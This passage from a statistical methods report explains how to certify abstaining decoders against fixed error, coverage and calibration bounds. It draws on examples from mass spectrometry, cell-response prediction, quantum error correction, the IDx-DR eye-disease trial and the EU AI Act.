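With probability at least 1 − *δ*, all the returned thresholds meet the limit, so the developer may pick any of them, even by comparing their coverage on the same examples. If no threshold passes, the method returns nothing.

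The Bonferroni correction, which is the simplest, divides *δ* by the number of thresholds, so a finer grid makes each test stricter. In an ImageNet experiment with 1,001 thresholds and a *δ* of 10%, each threshold would need a p-value of about 0.0001 or lower to pass.

Fixed-sequence testing avoids dividing *δ* among the thresholds. The developer orders the thresholds before looking at the examples, usually from strictest to most lenient, then tests each at the full *δ* and stops at the first failure. This is safe because the procedure can return a bad threshold only if it wrongly passes the first bad one in the sequence, which happens with probability at most *δ*.

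Suppose the invented decoder's 1,000 inputs were tuning data, with an error limit of 12.5% and a *δ* of 5%. At a threshold of 0.95, it made 16 errors in 400 answers, and the p-value is practically zero. At 0.85, it made 70 errors in 700 answers, and the p-value is 0.024. Fixed-sequence testing accepts both thresholds and stops at 0.65, where the error rate is 18%, so it allows 70% coverage. Bonferroni's correction for four thresholds requires a p-value of at most 0.0125, so it accepts only 0.95 and allows 40% coverage.

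The sequence can't start at a threshold that releases only a handful of answers, because even if all of them are correct, that is weak evidence of a low error rate. In the ImageNet experiment, Angelopoulos and colleagues ignored thresholds with fewer than 25 answers. With their error limit of 15% and *δ* of 10%, a threshold with 25 answers passes if at most one is wrong.

The failure probability, *δ*, is a real drawback of the method. In another experiment, which controlled two error rates at once on CIFAR-10 with a *δ* of 10%, one of the procedures exceeded the limits in 10% of random splits of the data.

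Neither algorithm replaces the final test on fresh data. That test is run at one fixed threshold, so it needs no correction for the thresholds tried earlier. But a threshold that only just qualified during tuning may well fail it. If the true error rate is 8%, a test on another 700 answers has about an even chance of demonstrating 90% accuracy, so the developer should leave some margin when choosing the threshold.

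### When a stricter threshold is less accurate

Raising the threshold often raises selective accuracy, but this is not guaranteed, because a higher threshold removes right answers along with wrong ones.

Suppose an electrical fault gives the hypothetical decoder 50 extra inputs. It answers them with a confidence of 0.99 but is right only 80% of the time.

| Threshold | Answers | Right | Selective accuracy |
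|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 50 | 40 | 80.0% |
| 0.95 | 450 | 424 | 94.2% |
| 0.85 | 750 | 670 | 89.3% |

A hospital that raised the threshold from 0.95 to 0.99 as a precaution would get about three and a half times as many errors per hundred answers. A guarantee for one threshold therefore doesn't extend to stricter ones, and anyone who changes the threshold after release needs a new test.

The dip also affects the algorithms. A fixed sequence that starts at 0.99 fails its first test and returns no threshold, although 0.95 would easily pass. Angelopoulos and colleagues allow several starting points, with *δ* divided among them. Starting at both 0.99 and 0.95, with 2.5% each, would find the 0.95 threshold. A binary search can also miss a good threshold, because after each test it discards half of the remaining thresholds on the assumption that the better ones are in the other half.

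Wang and colleagues assume that the error rate usually rises as the threshold becomes more lenient. COIN accepts a threshold only if its limit and those of all stricter thresholds are below the target. This protects against a lucky result at one threshold, but with the faulty inputs described above, it would also stop too early.

Some measures don't have this problem. Raising the threshold can never increase the share of OOD inputs that the decoder answers, or the share of all inputs that it answers wrongly, because each share has a fixed denominator.

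### Identifying molecules from mass spectra

A mass spectrometer breaks molecules apart and records the masses of the fragments. A learned decoder can use these masses to rank candidate molecules from a database. *When should we trust the annotation?* (Jürgens, De Waele and colleagues, 2026) applied selection with guaranteed risk to this task.

Their more accurate decoder, an ensemble of five transformers, ranked the true molecule first for only 17% of the 17,556 test spectra and in its top 20 for 57%. They chose thresholds on half of these spectra, with *δ* set to 0.1%, and measured the results on the other half.

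| Target error | True molecule first: coverage | Error | True molecule in top 20: coverage | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | none | – | 15.5% | 6.7% |
| 15% | 1.8% | 5.7% | 32.7% | 12.8% |
| 20% | 5.1% | 13.1% | 42.5% | 17.4% |
| 30% | 8.7% | 24.5% | 64.9% | 28.0% |
| 50% | 18.3% | 47.6% | 99.97% | 42.8% |

Every measured error rate was below its target, but the guarantee doesn't make a weak decoder useful. A chemist who needs the exact molecule and can accept one error in five gets an answer for about one spectrum in twenty. That rises to more than two in five if the chemist can work through a list of 20 candidates.

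The measured error is furthest below the target when the decoder answers few spectra. At a target of 15% for the exact molecule, it answered about 160 spectra in the second half. The search covers 14 thresholds here, so each gets a failure probability of about 0.007%. At that level, the bound allows at most eight errors in 160 answers, or 5%. Part of the gap between 5% and 15% comes from the very small *δ*, and a user who could accept a 5% chance of missing the target would get higher coverage.

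Jürgens and colleagues acknowledge that the true molecule was always among the candidates. In practice, it may be missing from the database, and then every answer is wrong. The guarantee does not cover this case, which is an out-of-distribution problem like those described earlier.

### Predicting how cells respond

The guarantee also depends on future inputs coming from the same population as the labelled examples. In *A low-rank decoder bottleneck bounds reliability in foundation-model perturbation prediction*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the populations differ.

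The decoders predict how the activity of a cell's genes changes when an experimenter suppresses one gene. Combining three pretrained encoders with four human cell lines gives 12 configurations, each with about 950 to 1,080 held-out gene suppressions. The confidence score is the distance from the predicted response to the most similar response in the training data, and a small distance means high confidence.

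Each prediction in Zhang and colleagues' study is a long list of changes, so they scored it by its correlation with the observed changes rather than as right or wrong. They used Learn-then-Test to find a threshold at which the accepted predictions would have a mean correlation of at least 0.30. They set *δ* at 10%, tested 201 thresholds with a Bonferroni correction, and repeated the procedure on 200 random splits of the data.

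It found thresholds for 11 of the 12 configurations. Counting the remaining configuration as keeping no predictions, the decoders kept 67% on average. No certified split in any configuration had a mean correlation below 0.30. The accepted predictions had average correlations between 0.47 and 0.57, so the guarantee held by a wide margin.

They then replaced the random split with a deliberately unfair one. They chose the threshold on the half of the held-out suppressions whose measured responses were closest to the training data, and applied it to the other half. The mean correlation of the accepted predictions fell below 0.30 in 11 of the 12 configurations.

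The second split is harsher than most real changes, and it sorts the cases by their measured responses, which nobody would know before the experiment. But biologists often want predictions for genes unlike those already tested, so the direction of the change is realistic. The confidence score did not screen out enough of the hard cases, even though it measures distance from the training data.

Some changes do less damage. In a separate test without a formal guarantee, Zhang and colleagues chose one threshold for all configurations, then refitted it with one cell line or encoder left out. The accuracy of accepted predictions on the omitted cell line or encoder hardly changed. Developers therefore need test cases that include the changes they expect. A larger sample of the old cases would have tightened the limit without making it valid after the change.

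### Why 6,000 samples can be worth about 100

The binomial limit assumes that test cases are independent. The 6,000 samples that Torrielli and colleagues drew are not independent, because they come from 20 secret words. If an activation oracle can easily identify "moon", it will get most of the 300 samples for that word right, so the later ones add little information about how it performs on other words.

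The formula that gave the effective number of votes among similar decoders also estimates how many independent samples the data are worth:

effective samples = *N* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

*N* is the total number of samples, *m* is the number per word, and *ρ* is the correlation between samples of the same word. The 6,000 samples are equivalent to 194 independent samples if the correlation is 0.1, and to 20 if it is 1. A correlation of 1 means that an oracle gets a given word either always right or always wrong.

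Suppose an oracle's accuracy averages 40% across 20 words, with a standard deviation of 20 points between words. Treating all samples as independent gives a standard error of 0.6 points. Treating each word's average as a single observation gives 20 ÷ √20, or 4.5 points, about the same as for 120 independent samples. Testing another 20 words would reduce this error, while adding a hundred prompts per word would barely change it.

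Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, worked out standard errors for language model tests with grouped data like these. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for language model tests, cites that work for the finding that these standard errors can be more than three times as large as the usual ones. When the standard error is three times as large, the data give only as much precision as a ninth as many independent samples.

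The simplest remedy for a release test is to count groups. Testers could treat an oracle as successful on a word if it names the word in at least 80% of the samples, then apply the binomial limit to the number of words. Success on all 20 words would show only that the oracle succeeds on at least 86% of similar words. Showing 90% would take at least 29 words, however many prompts the testers use for each.

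Another remedy is to resample whole groups when estimating uncertainty. In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues had about 735 drug-dose combinations from 268 drugs. They resampled by drug so that several doses of one drug would not count as independent evidence.

The same issue affects the mass spectra, because the 17,556 test spectra come from only 2,998 molecules, about six each. If a molecule's spectra are split between the two halves, the second half partly tests the threshold on molecules that were used to set it. For a brain-to-text decoder, the natural group is the recording day, so 1,000 sentences from five days are weak evidence of how the decoder will perform on a sixth day.

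### Requiring every criterion to pass

A release decision usually involves several criteria, each with its own limit. If the decoder has to pass every test, testers do not need to correct for the number of tests, although they do need such a correction when choosing among thresholds.

Suppose a decoder meets the accuracy criterion but has too high an OOD false-positive rate. It can be released only if it passes the false-positive test by luck, which happens at most 5% of the time. Requiring it to pass the other tests as well can only lower its chance of release. The chance of releasing a decoder that violates at least one criterion is therefore at most 5%, however many criteria there are and however their results are related. Statisticians call this the intersection–union rule. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove an equivalent result for controlling several error rates at once by using the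 largest of the p-values.

Trying many thresholds is different because each one is another chance for a bad threshold to pass by luck. The same problem arises when a developer tests ten decoders and releases whichever one passes.

A good decoder can fail by chance, and it has to pass every test. A decoder with a true accuracy of 93% and a true false-positive rate of 0.1% meets criteria of at least 90% and below 1%, but may not pass the tests for them. With 700 released answers, it passes the accuracy test 87% of the time. With 300 OOD inputs, a single false positive is enough to fail, so it passes the false-positive test only 74% of the time, although its true rate is a tenth of the limit. If the two results are independent, it passes both tests 64% of the time.

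Each additional test makes a good decoder less likely to be released. If the tests are independent and it has a 90% chance of passing each one, its chance of passing them all is 66% with four tests and 43% with eight. To have a 90% chance of passing all four, it would need a 97.4% chance on each.

Larger tests solve this without weakening any criterion. With 1,000 OOD inputs, the decoder could make up to four false positives and still demonstrate a false-positive rate below 1%. It would pass that test more than 99% of the time and both tests 86% of the time. Collecting more ordinary inputs would then help most, because the accuracy test would cause nearly all the remaining failures.

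## How bounds are chosen and fixed before testing

Developers can use the exact binomial limit to test whether a decoder meets a bound of 90%, but they need another way to decide whether 90% is the right bound. They can base the bound on how serious errors and abstentions would be, on the performance of the method they want to replace, or on a pilot study. Each of these approaches can produce a bad bound, and even a good bound is useless if the developers can change it after seeing the results.

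### Deriving a bound from costs

Suppose a brain-to-text user needs 20 seconds to repeat a sentence that the decoder withholds, and 100 seconds to notice and correct a wrong one. If an answer has probability *p* of being right, releasing it costs (1 − *p*) × 100 seconds on average, and withholding it costs 20. Releasing is cheaper when:

(1 − *p*) × 100 < 20, which means *p* > 0.8

If a wrong answer has penalty *W* and an abstention has penalty *A*, the threshold is 1 − *A* ÷ *W*. This is Chow's rule, given earlier as 1 − *c* for an error penalty of 1. When *p* is accurate, the rule picks the option with the lower expected penalty for every input, so no other rule has a lower average penalty.

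The hypothetical decoder should therefore release the answers it scores at 0.95 and 0.85, which are right more than 80% of the time, and withhold the rest. This rule gives the lowest total penalty over its 1,000 inputs.

| Threshold | Wrong answers | Abstentions | Average cost per sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 16 | 600 | 13.6 seconds |
| 0.85 | 70 | 300 | 13.0 seconds |
| 0.65 | 160 | 100 | 18.0 seconds |
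| 0.45 | 230 | 0 | 23.0 seconds |

Withholding every sentence would cost 20 seconds each, so a decoder that never abstains is worse than none at all.

Chow's rule applies to single answers, while a release criterion usually limits an average. A decoder breaks even at a selective accuracy of 80%, above which it saves time compared with withholding everything. Requiring only this is weak, because the invented decoder would pass at a threshold of 0.65, where its selective accuracy is 82%, although its users would lose five seconds per sentence compared with a threshold of 0.85.

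A better bound on selective accuracy is based on the average time per sentence that users will accept. If they accept at most 15 seconds at 70% coverage, and each abstention takes 20 seconds, abstentions use 0.3 × 20 = 6 seconds of that average, which leaves 9 for errors. At 100 seconds per error, the error rate among released answers can be at most 9 ÷ (0.7 × 100), or 12.9%, so selective accuracy must be at least 87.1%.

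The same kind of budget gives a bound on the out-of-distribution (OOD) false-positive rate. Suppose 2% of recordings contain no attempt to speak, and the user will tolerate one invented sentence per thousand recordings. The rate can then be at most 0.001 ÷ 0.02, or 5%. If 10% contain no such attempt, it can be at most 1%.

Costs can also suggest a limit on calibration error. Releasing answers with a score of 0.85 is a mistake only if their true accuracy is below 80%, more than five points under the score. Since 300 of the 700 released answers have that score, a gap that large would push the expected calibration error (ECE) over the released answers above 0.02, so requiring an ECE of at most 0.02 rules it out.

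The time needed to correct a mistake is usually a guess. The threshold rises from 80% to 95% if a wrong sentence takes 400 seconds to correct, and falls to 60% if it takes 50. A developer who wants to release a weak decoder can therefore lower the threshold by assuming that mistakes are quick to correct. Users are better placed to estimate this time because they will have to deal with the mistakes. It is also worth repeating the calculation with a pessimistic estimate.

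### Matching the method being replaced

If people already use another method, its error rate is an obvious bound. Guang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *CoDecoder*, worked this way when they designed a small neural network for quantum error correction. The network answers the runs on which it is confident and passes the rest to a slower, established decoder. To decide how many runs to pass on, they took the failure count *M* of a good existing decoder on calibration runs and set a target below it:

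most failures allowed = *M* − 2√(2*M*)

The difference between two independent counts near *M* has a standard deviation of about √(2*M*) from chance alone, so the target is set two standard deviations below *M*. In one case, an established matching decoder failed on 2,631 of 200,000 calibration runs, which put *M* at about that figure and the target at 2,486. The best combination failed 2,508 times, fewer than matching but still above the target. Under a second rule, also fixed in advance, the setting with the fewest failures was then used for the real test.

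A bound based on an old method's performance is only as good as that method. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) cites three earlier studies in which ophthalmologists who examined the eye directly found, on average, 33%, 34% and 73% of cases of diabetic eye disease. A new system could miss two thirds of cases and still match the lowest of these figures. The spread is also a reason to run both methods on the same patients instead of taking the old method's performance from the literature.

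Standards can slip when each version is compared only with the one before it. If each update is allowed to be two points less accurate than the last, five updates can take a decoder from 90% to 80% without failing a test. A fixed minimum accuracy for all versions prevents this.

### What a pilot shows to be attainable

Suppose a decoder gets 184 of 200 released answers (92%) right in a pilot. By the exact lower confidence limit, its true accuracy could plausibly be as low as 88%. If the developers set the bound at 92%, the decoder will probably fail the test, because a decoder whose true accuracy equals the bound rarely passes.

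If the developers lowered the bound from 90% to 88%, they would be choosing it to help the decoder pass, because nothing in the pilot shows that 88% is enough for the users. With 700 released answers in the final test, a decoder with a true accuracy of 92% would demonstrate 88% about 97% of the time, compared with 54% for a bound of 90%.

Pilots also tend to take place in easier conditions. An almost identical predecessor of the system that Abràmoff and colleagues tested found 97% of cases in a laboratory dataset, but the system itself found 87% in the trial. Abràmoff and colleagues suggest several causes, including a stricter reference standard, photographs taken by clinic staff with four hours of training, and less selective recruitment of patients. The system would have failed a bound of 95% based on the laboratory result.

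A pilot is more useful for deciding how large the test must be, or whether the decoder needs more work first.

### Numbers copied from other papers

Developers can avoid this work by copying a round number from another paper, but the number may mean very little. *Speak When You See It* (Chen, 2026) studies a benchmark for assistants that watch someone through a head-mounted camera, confirm each finished step and point out mistakes. Mistake detection is usually scored with F1, which combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of mistakes caught. Published systems reach at most 0.27, so a developer might think 0.30 is a demanding bound.

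Chen's timer, which does not use the video, scores 0.373. It raises an alarm 25 seconds into every step and declares the step complete at 30 seconds. The scoring accepts an alarm within 15 seconds of the marked mistake, so an alarm at a well-chosen fixed time often counts. The timer confirms no step in time, so a second bound on confirmations would reject it. But another rule that does not use the video confirms 56.1% of mistake-free steps in time, though it never catches a mistake.

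Chen calculates the best combinations of the two scores that a system can achieve without the video, and recommends reporting how far a system exceeds them. Decoder developers can do the same with the noise and shuffled signals described earlier. If a bound is lower than the score a decoder gets without its signal, passing it doesn't show that the decoder can decode.

### What to fix before the test

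The test result depends on many choices besides the bound. The table lists what developers should write down before the test, with an example of how a later change could help the decoder pass.

| What to fix | Details to record | How a later change could help |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder | Weights, language model, signal processing, random seeds | A retrained version may have learned from the test errors |
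| Threshold | The exact score | Moving it from 0.85 to 0.95 raises the invented decoder's accuracy from 90% to 96%, at much lower coverage |
| Test inputs | Source, number, method of sampling | Testers could keep adding inputs until the result looks good |
| OOD sets | Each kind and its size | Pooling 900 blank recordings with 100 Spanish sentences turns a rate of 50% on Spanish into 5% overall |
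| Bins | Edges, and which answers count | Merging two bins lowers the invented decoder's ECE from 0.019 to 0.007 |
| Exclusions | Grounds for removing an input, and how to count it | Dropping a bad recording session removes its errors |
| Statistics | Type of limit, failure probability, grouping of related samples | Treating samples of the same word as independent makes the estimate look far more precise |
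| Consequence of failure | Who decides, and what happens to the decoder | Developers could relabel a failed test as a trial run |

Freezing a decoder can require controlling its random numbers as well as saving its weights. Guang and colleagues used a decoder called Relay-BP, which draws some of its settings from a random generator. If the generator keeps running from one input to the next, the decoder's answer to an input can depend on which inputs came before. In one test, they restarted the generator for every run the decoder received, using a seed tied to that run's number.

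Exclusions need the most thought because some recordings are unusable. The plan should specify how to identify them from the recording alone, and whether they count as abstentions or are left out of the results.

### What happens when testers look first

The simplest way to make a bound meaningless is to choose it after the test, because the developers can then set one that any decoder would pass. Suppose they compute the lower limit on accuracy from the test results and round it down to get the bound. A decoder with 630 right answers out of 700 would get a bound of 87%, and one with 560 would get 77%, so both would pass.

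Excluding data for a reason that looks sound also makes a test less reliable. For example, a decoder whose true accuracy is exactly 90% should fail a test that requires it to demonstrate more than 90%. If the test has seven recording sessions with 100 released answers each, the decoder may, as before, make at most 56 errors and has a 4% chance of passing by luck.

Suppose the decoder makes 63 errors and fails. The developers look through the results, see that one session had 17 errors, and learn that a cable was loose that day. Without that session, the decoder made 46 errors in 600 answers. The limit for 600 answers is 47, so it passes.

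The cable may have been loose, but one session always has the most errors, even if nothing went wrong in it, and people who look for an explanation will often find one. If the developers can always drop the worst session after a failure, this decoder's chance of passing rises from 4% to about 11%. If they had checked the cables for all seven sessions before seeing any scores, the exclusion would have been legitimate.

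### The IDx-DR trial

Diabetes can damage the retina, and many people with diabetes skip the eye examinations that would catch this early. IDx-DR checks four photographs taken at a primary care office for this damage and gives its result without a doctor reading the images. Its maker, IDx, funded a trial that enrolled 900 patients at ten US sites in 2017, reported by Abràmoff and colleagues.

The trial tested sensitivity, the share of patients with more than mild disease that the system detects, and specificity, the share of the other patients that it clears. The plan required the trial to show a sensitivity above 75% and a specificity above 77.5%, each with a one-sided error probability of 2.5%. Both had to succeed, so the intersection–union rule applies. The protocol, *A Multicenter Study to Evaluate Performance of an Automated Device*, set a target of 845 patients after exclusions.

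IDx could not adjust the system during the trial. An outside contractor locked the system, including its threshold, before the trial began. The contractor also serviced it and held the images and results in escrow until the database was final. There were no interim analyses. A separate reading centre, which did not see the system's results, graded more detailed photographs of the same eyes, and the system was scored against those grades.

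The plan allowed one change during the trial. If too few patients had the disease, the statistician could start recruiting people with high blood sugar, without seeing any results from the system or the reading centre. The statistician did so, and the analysis corrected specificity for the change using a method already specified in the plan.

| | Minimum tested | Level assumed in planning | Result | 95% interval |
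|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 75% | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8–91.2% |
| Specificity | 77.5% | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3–92.7% |

The trial succeeded on both measures. The paper's abstract compares the results with 85% and 82.5%, which makes the sensitivity result seem stronger than it is. The estimate of 87.2% is above 85%, but the lower end of its interval is 81.8%, so the trial showed that sensitivity was above 75% but not that it was above 85%. For specificity, the lower end of the interval is above both figures.

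Abràmoff and colleagues also report that, of 852 patients with a complete reference grading, 33 (3.9%) got no result because the system rejected their photographs as too poor. Ten of those 33 had the disease. Counting these ten as missed would lower the observed sensitivity from 87.4% (173 of 198) to 83.2% (173 of 208), with a lower limit of about 77%, still above the minimum. This count is harsh, because a clinic can send a patient without a result to an eye doctor. If the system had been wrong about all of another 40 patients who lacked a reference grading, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%, and the trial would still have succeeded.

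Success did not depend on the share of patients who got a result, and that share varied widely. In *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues (2026) used the system at a German diabetes hospital, where only 555 of 875 patients (63.4%) got a result. Staff could not photograph the retinas of 92 patients, and the system rejected the photographs of the other 228.

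Staff in the trial could retake rejected photographs and widen the pupils with eye drops, while Hunfeld and colleagues allowed neither. At the first attempt, 64.7% of the trial's patients had usable photographs, which is close to the German figure, so the retakes and drops may explain most of the difference. But the patients also differed, since the German study included people already known to have eye disease. A bound on coverage therefore has to specify how many attempts each input gets.

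The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR in 2018 as the first AI system in medicine to make a diagnosis on its own. FDA's order also set rules for later devices of the same type, including clinical performance testing. Some later minimums were higher. Innolitics, which republishes FDA's device summaries, lists minimums of 82% for sensitivity and 87% for specificity for AEYE-DS, a competing system cleared in November 2022. AEYE-DS reached 93.0% and 91.4% in a study of 531 patients.

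An updated version of IDx-DR received clearance in June 2022 without a new trial. According to Innolitics, its maker tested the update on data from the original trial and compared it with the previous version. This spared hundreds of patients another examination, but the previous version's results on those patients had been public since 2018, so the data could no longer serve as an untouched test set.

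### Freezing a decoder before its test data exist

A third party doesn't need to hold the test data if the data don't exist yet. Guang and colleagues published their plan on GitHub, fixing the networks, the thresholds, the settings of the competing decoders, the statistics, the size of the test set and the command that would run the analysis.

They then took the seed for the simulator that generated the test runs from drand, a public service that issues random numbers at regular intervals. They used the first number issued at least ten minutes after GitHub had logged the plan. Nobody could have tuned a threshold to those runs, because the seed was unpredictable.

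The main test used one to two million simulated runs for each of six grid sizes, from 7 by 7 to 17 by 17 data qubits. At each size, the new decoder had to fail less often and run faster than each of eight competing decoders. It met all 48 accuracy requirements and 46 of the 48 speed requirements. It was slower than plain matching, the simplest competitor, on two grids. On the 7 by 7 grid, it took 11.94 microseconds per run and matching took 11.89. On the 9 by 9 grid, it took 28.93 and matching took 26.30.

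Guang and colleagues report that the claim fails at both sizes because the plan required a shorter time, although a difference of 0.05 microseconds hardly matters in practice and plain matching made nearly twice as many errors on the 7 by 7 grid. A third failure occurred on a larger code of another type, where a competing decoder was faster than every version of their decoder that met the accuracy requirement.

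For the 9 by 9 grid, they trained a smaller network, registered a new test and generated a million fresh runs. The smaller network failed 11,978 times, against 27,028 for plain matching and 12,802 for the better matching decoder, and it was faster than both. It therefore passed, but the claim was narrower because the new test required it to beat two competitors instead of eight. It also made more errors than the larger network, which failed 10,326 times on the same runs.

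Some of the work departed from the original plans. In an earlier test, Guang and colleagues changed a rule for selecting configurations after registering it, but before reading the data that would confirm the result. They never registered one of their most accurate methods, which combines the answers of two neural decoders, but they fitted it on separate data and fixed it before the test. A table in the paper lists the status of each result, so readers can give less weight to those that were less strictly planned in advance.

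### A probe that passed one comparison out of four

*Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) describes a decoder that was stopped by a frozen bound. Sion wanted to know whether a language model's activations just before a choice contain the path the model is about to reject. The decoder was a probe, a small model trained to read one piece of information from the activations, and it had no option to abstain.

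The language model, Gemma-4-31B, read the rules of a small artificial world and chose action A or B. The probe then had to pick, from six candidates, the state two steps along the rejected path. Sion tested the probe on pairs of worlds that differed in that path and counted a pair as correct only if the probe got both worlds right. Independent random guesses would do this for one pair in 36 on average, or 2.8%.

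Sion generated the test worlds in advance, sealed them, and opened them once, after freezing the probe and the methods it would be compared with. Under the plan, fewer than 180 usable pairs, or fewer than 100 groups of related worlds, would make the result "insufficient" instead of positive or negative. There were 293 pairs from 200 groups. To succeed, the probe had to beat each of four simpler methods, with the 95% interval for its advantage entirely above zero.

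| Competing method | Its accuracy | Probe's advantage | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe reading only the average of the prompt's word vectors | 0.0% | +2.0 points | +0.7 to +3.8 |
| Same probe trained on shuffled answers | 2.0% | 0.0 points | −2.1 to +2.0 |
| Simple features of the text, plus the model's choice | 19.5% | −17.4 points | −22.0 to −12.9 |
| Ruling out other states first | about 2.0% | +0.1 points | −1.6 to +2.0 |

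The probe got 2.0% of pairs right, slightly below the rate for random guesses. It passed only the comparison with a method that got no pairs right. If Sion had decided after the test which comparison mattered, or had required the probe to pass only one, a probe with no apparent ability could have passed.

Sion had reason to expect this result, because the probe had scored 3.0% on the development data and the text features 15.6%. Sion still ran the test as planned, without changing the probe or the criterion, and reported that the hypothesis had not met its criterion.

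When Sion investigated the failure, this type of probe could not reliably identify even states named in the prompt, so the result doesn't show that the rejected path is absent from the activations. A frozen test can show that a decoder falls short without showing why, so Sion labelled everything after the test as exploratory.

### The requirement in the EU AI Act

Article 9 of the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, will soon require providers of high-risk AI systems to test them before release against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that the providers have defined in advance. These metrics and thresholds must suit the system's purpose.

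This duty does not apply yet. It was due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that entered into force a few days earlier, on 27 July, postponed it, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new dates for the part of the Act that contains Article 9:

- 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, credit checks and law enforcement
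- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices

An eye-disease system or a brain implant would normally belong to the second group. Systems on the market before the relevant date are generally exempt unless their makers significantly change the design afterwards.

Article 9 sets no numerical thresholds. A provider could define a very low threshold in advance and pass, although it would have to argue that the threshold suits the purpose. The Act therefore deals more directly with developers changing bounds after the test than with bounds that were too weak from the start.

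### When a fixed bound turns out to be wrong

One objection to fixing bounds before testing is that developers know least about a decoder at that point. The test may reveal that they misjudged how much harm an error would do, forgot a kind of input or chose a poor measure. Holding them to the original bound could then mean rejecting a good decoder or releasing a bad one.

In a redesigned experiment from Sion's later work, the probe had to choose between two candidates in each of two worlds, and the right answer switched from one world to the other. The plan put the chance of getting both right by guessing at 25%. But a probe that always gives opposite answers in the two worlds gets both right half the time, even if it picks at random which answer goes with which world. In a simulation, such a probe passed the planned test for a discovery every time.

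Sion was right to replace that rule, even though it was already in the plan. The new rule tested accuracy in single worlds, where guessing gives 50%, and Sion checked by simulation that it produced false discoveries in about 2.5% of cases or fewer. Sion recorded the change and froze the new rule before collecting the new activations. The probe then got 52.1% right in the most important condition, which was not significantly better than guessing.

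Developers may revise a bound if they then test the decoder against the new one on data they haven't seen. They should also publish the original bound and the decoder's result against it. If the test exposed the mistake in the original bound, its data can help set the new bound but can't also show that the decoder meets it. Guang and colleagues followed this order when they replaced their network for the 9 by 9 grid.

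Each time developers revise a decoder and test it again, even on fresh data, an inadequate decoder has another chance of up to 5% to pass by luck. Over five independent tests, the chance of at least one such pass can reach 23%. Developers who expect to need several attempts can divide the 5% among those attempts in advance. Whether or not they do, they should report every attempt.

Fresh test data are also much harder to get in some fields than in others. A simulator can produce another million quantum runs overnight. Another trial like IDx-DR's would need hundreds of patients, and a brain-to-text decoder may have only one user to supply new recordings. Where fresh data are that scarce, it makes sense to keep part of the original test set sealed for a second attempt, even though this makes the first test smaller.

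## Applying all the criteria to one release decision

Each release criterion limits one measure, and a useless decoder can meet any one of them. Requiring several together works because a decoder that meets one without being useful usually fails another.

### Four useless decoders

Suppose testers try four deliberately bad decoders on the same 1,000 inputs as the invented decoder.

| Useless decoder | What it achieves | What catches it |
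|---|---|---|
| Answers only the 20 easiest inputs, all correctly | Selective accuracy of 100%, with a lower limit of 86% | Coverage of 2% |
| Answers everything and always states its average accuracy, 77% | ECE of zero | Selective accuracy of 77% at any coverage; it also answers every out-of-distribution (OOD) input |
| Always abstains | OOD false-positive rate of zero | Coverage of zero |
| Two copies of a model that is right 60% of the time | Agreement of 100% | Selective accuracy of 60% |

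Two decoders that are copies of the same good model are harder to detect, because they would pass the accuracy test as well as the agreement criterion. The agreement criterion would then test nothing, so the plan has to specify how the second decoder differs from the first.

Real systems can come close to these extremes. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) had a language model answer factual questions and released only answers whose calibrated confidence was above a threshold. At a threshold of 0.85, the system answered two of 2,000 TriviaQA questions, both correctly. The rule that Manchingal and colleagues tested on TriviaQA released answers to only 1% to 6% of questions, and 94% to 100% of those answers were correct.

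A decoder that always abstains is also a useful baseline. Terven and colleagues gave 1 − *τ* points for a right answer at threshold *τ*, −*τ* for a wrong answer and zero for an abstention. On a second set of questions, NQ-Open, every method they tried averaged below zero, so always abstaining would have scored better.

Agreement among near-copies of a model can also be weak evidence that an answer is right. *Agreement versus Softmax under Spatial Disambiguation* (2026) compared ten checkpoints (versions saved during training) of one model that has to pick the right object among similar ones. All ten agreed on 18.4% of queries, but 35.3% of those answers were wrong. An ordinary confidence threshold that answered the same share of queries had an error rate of 29.4%.

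### A reader that calls every comparison a tie

*Contract-Explicit Evaluation* (Lu, Zhu and Li, 2026) gives a real example of full marks on one measure and the worst possible result on another. It also shows that the ranking of two systems that extract facts from documents can depend on the version of the answer key, the scoring formula and the threshold. Of 57 comparisons, 13 reversed when one of these changed.

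Lu and colleagues trained a small network, which they call a reader, to combine the scores and either rank two systems or label them tied. A good reader labels the systems tied in the 13 unstable comparisons and ranks them in the other 44.

| Reader | Ties on 13 unstable comparisons (more is better) | Ties on 44 stable comparisons (fewer is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Gives every score equal weight within each document | 13 | 44 |
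| Uses one answer key | 7 | 19 |
| Best fixed rule | 7 | 13 |
| Learned reader | 5 | 7 |

The equal-weight reader declared a tie every time, so in this report's terms it is the decoder that always abstains. It was perfect on the first measure and useless on the second. Lu and colleagues call the first measure "coverage", but it counts ties, not answers. The learned reader had the fewest unnecessary ties but missed the first measure's minimum by one comparison.

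In a second round with more comparisons, a reader had to meet three criteria:

- wrong rankings: at most 20%, judged by a different answer key
- ties on unstable comparisons: at least 19 of 52
- ties on stable comparisons: at most 65 of 155

One trivial competitor copied the ranking from a single answer key and never declared a tie. It met the first and third criteria but flagged none of the unstable comparisons. Another always ranked by the median of the scores. It declared no unnecessary ties, but it also flagged no unstable comparisons, and 20.7% of its rankings were wrong.

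The learned reader met all three criteria once Lu and colleagues added a rule that it could rank two systems only if a reference answer key gave the same order. It also met them without its calibrated confidence threshold, so passing every criterion doesn't show that every part of a system is needed.

### How one change moves the other measures

The next table shows what happens to the invented decoder when its developers change one thing. Each measure except coverage and the OOD rate is computed on the released answers.

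| Change | Coverage | Selective accuracy | ECE | Agreement | OOD false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (threshold 0.85) | 70% | 90% | 0.019 | 90% | Starting level |
| Raise the threshold to 0.95 | 40% | 96% | 0.010 | Probably higher | Same or lower |
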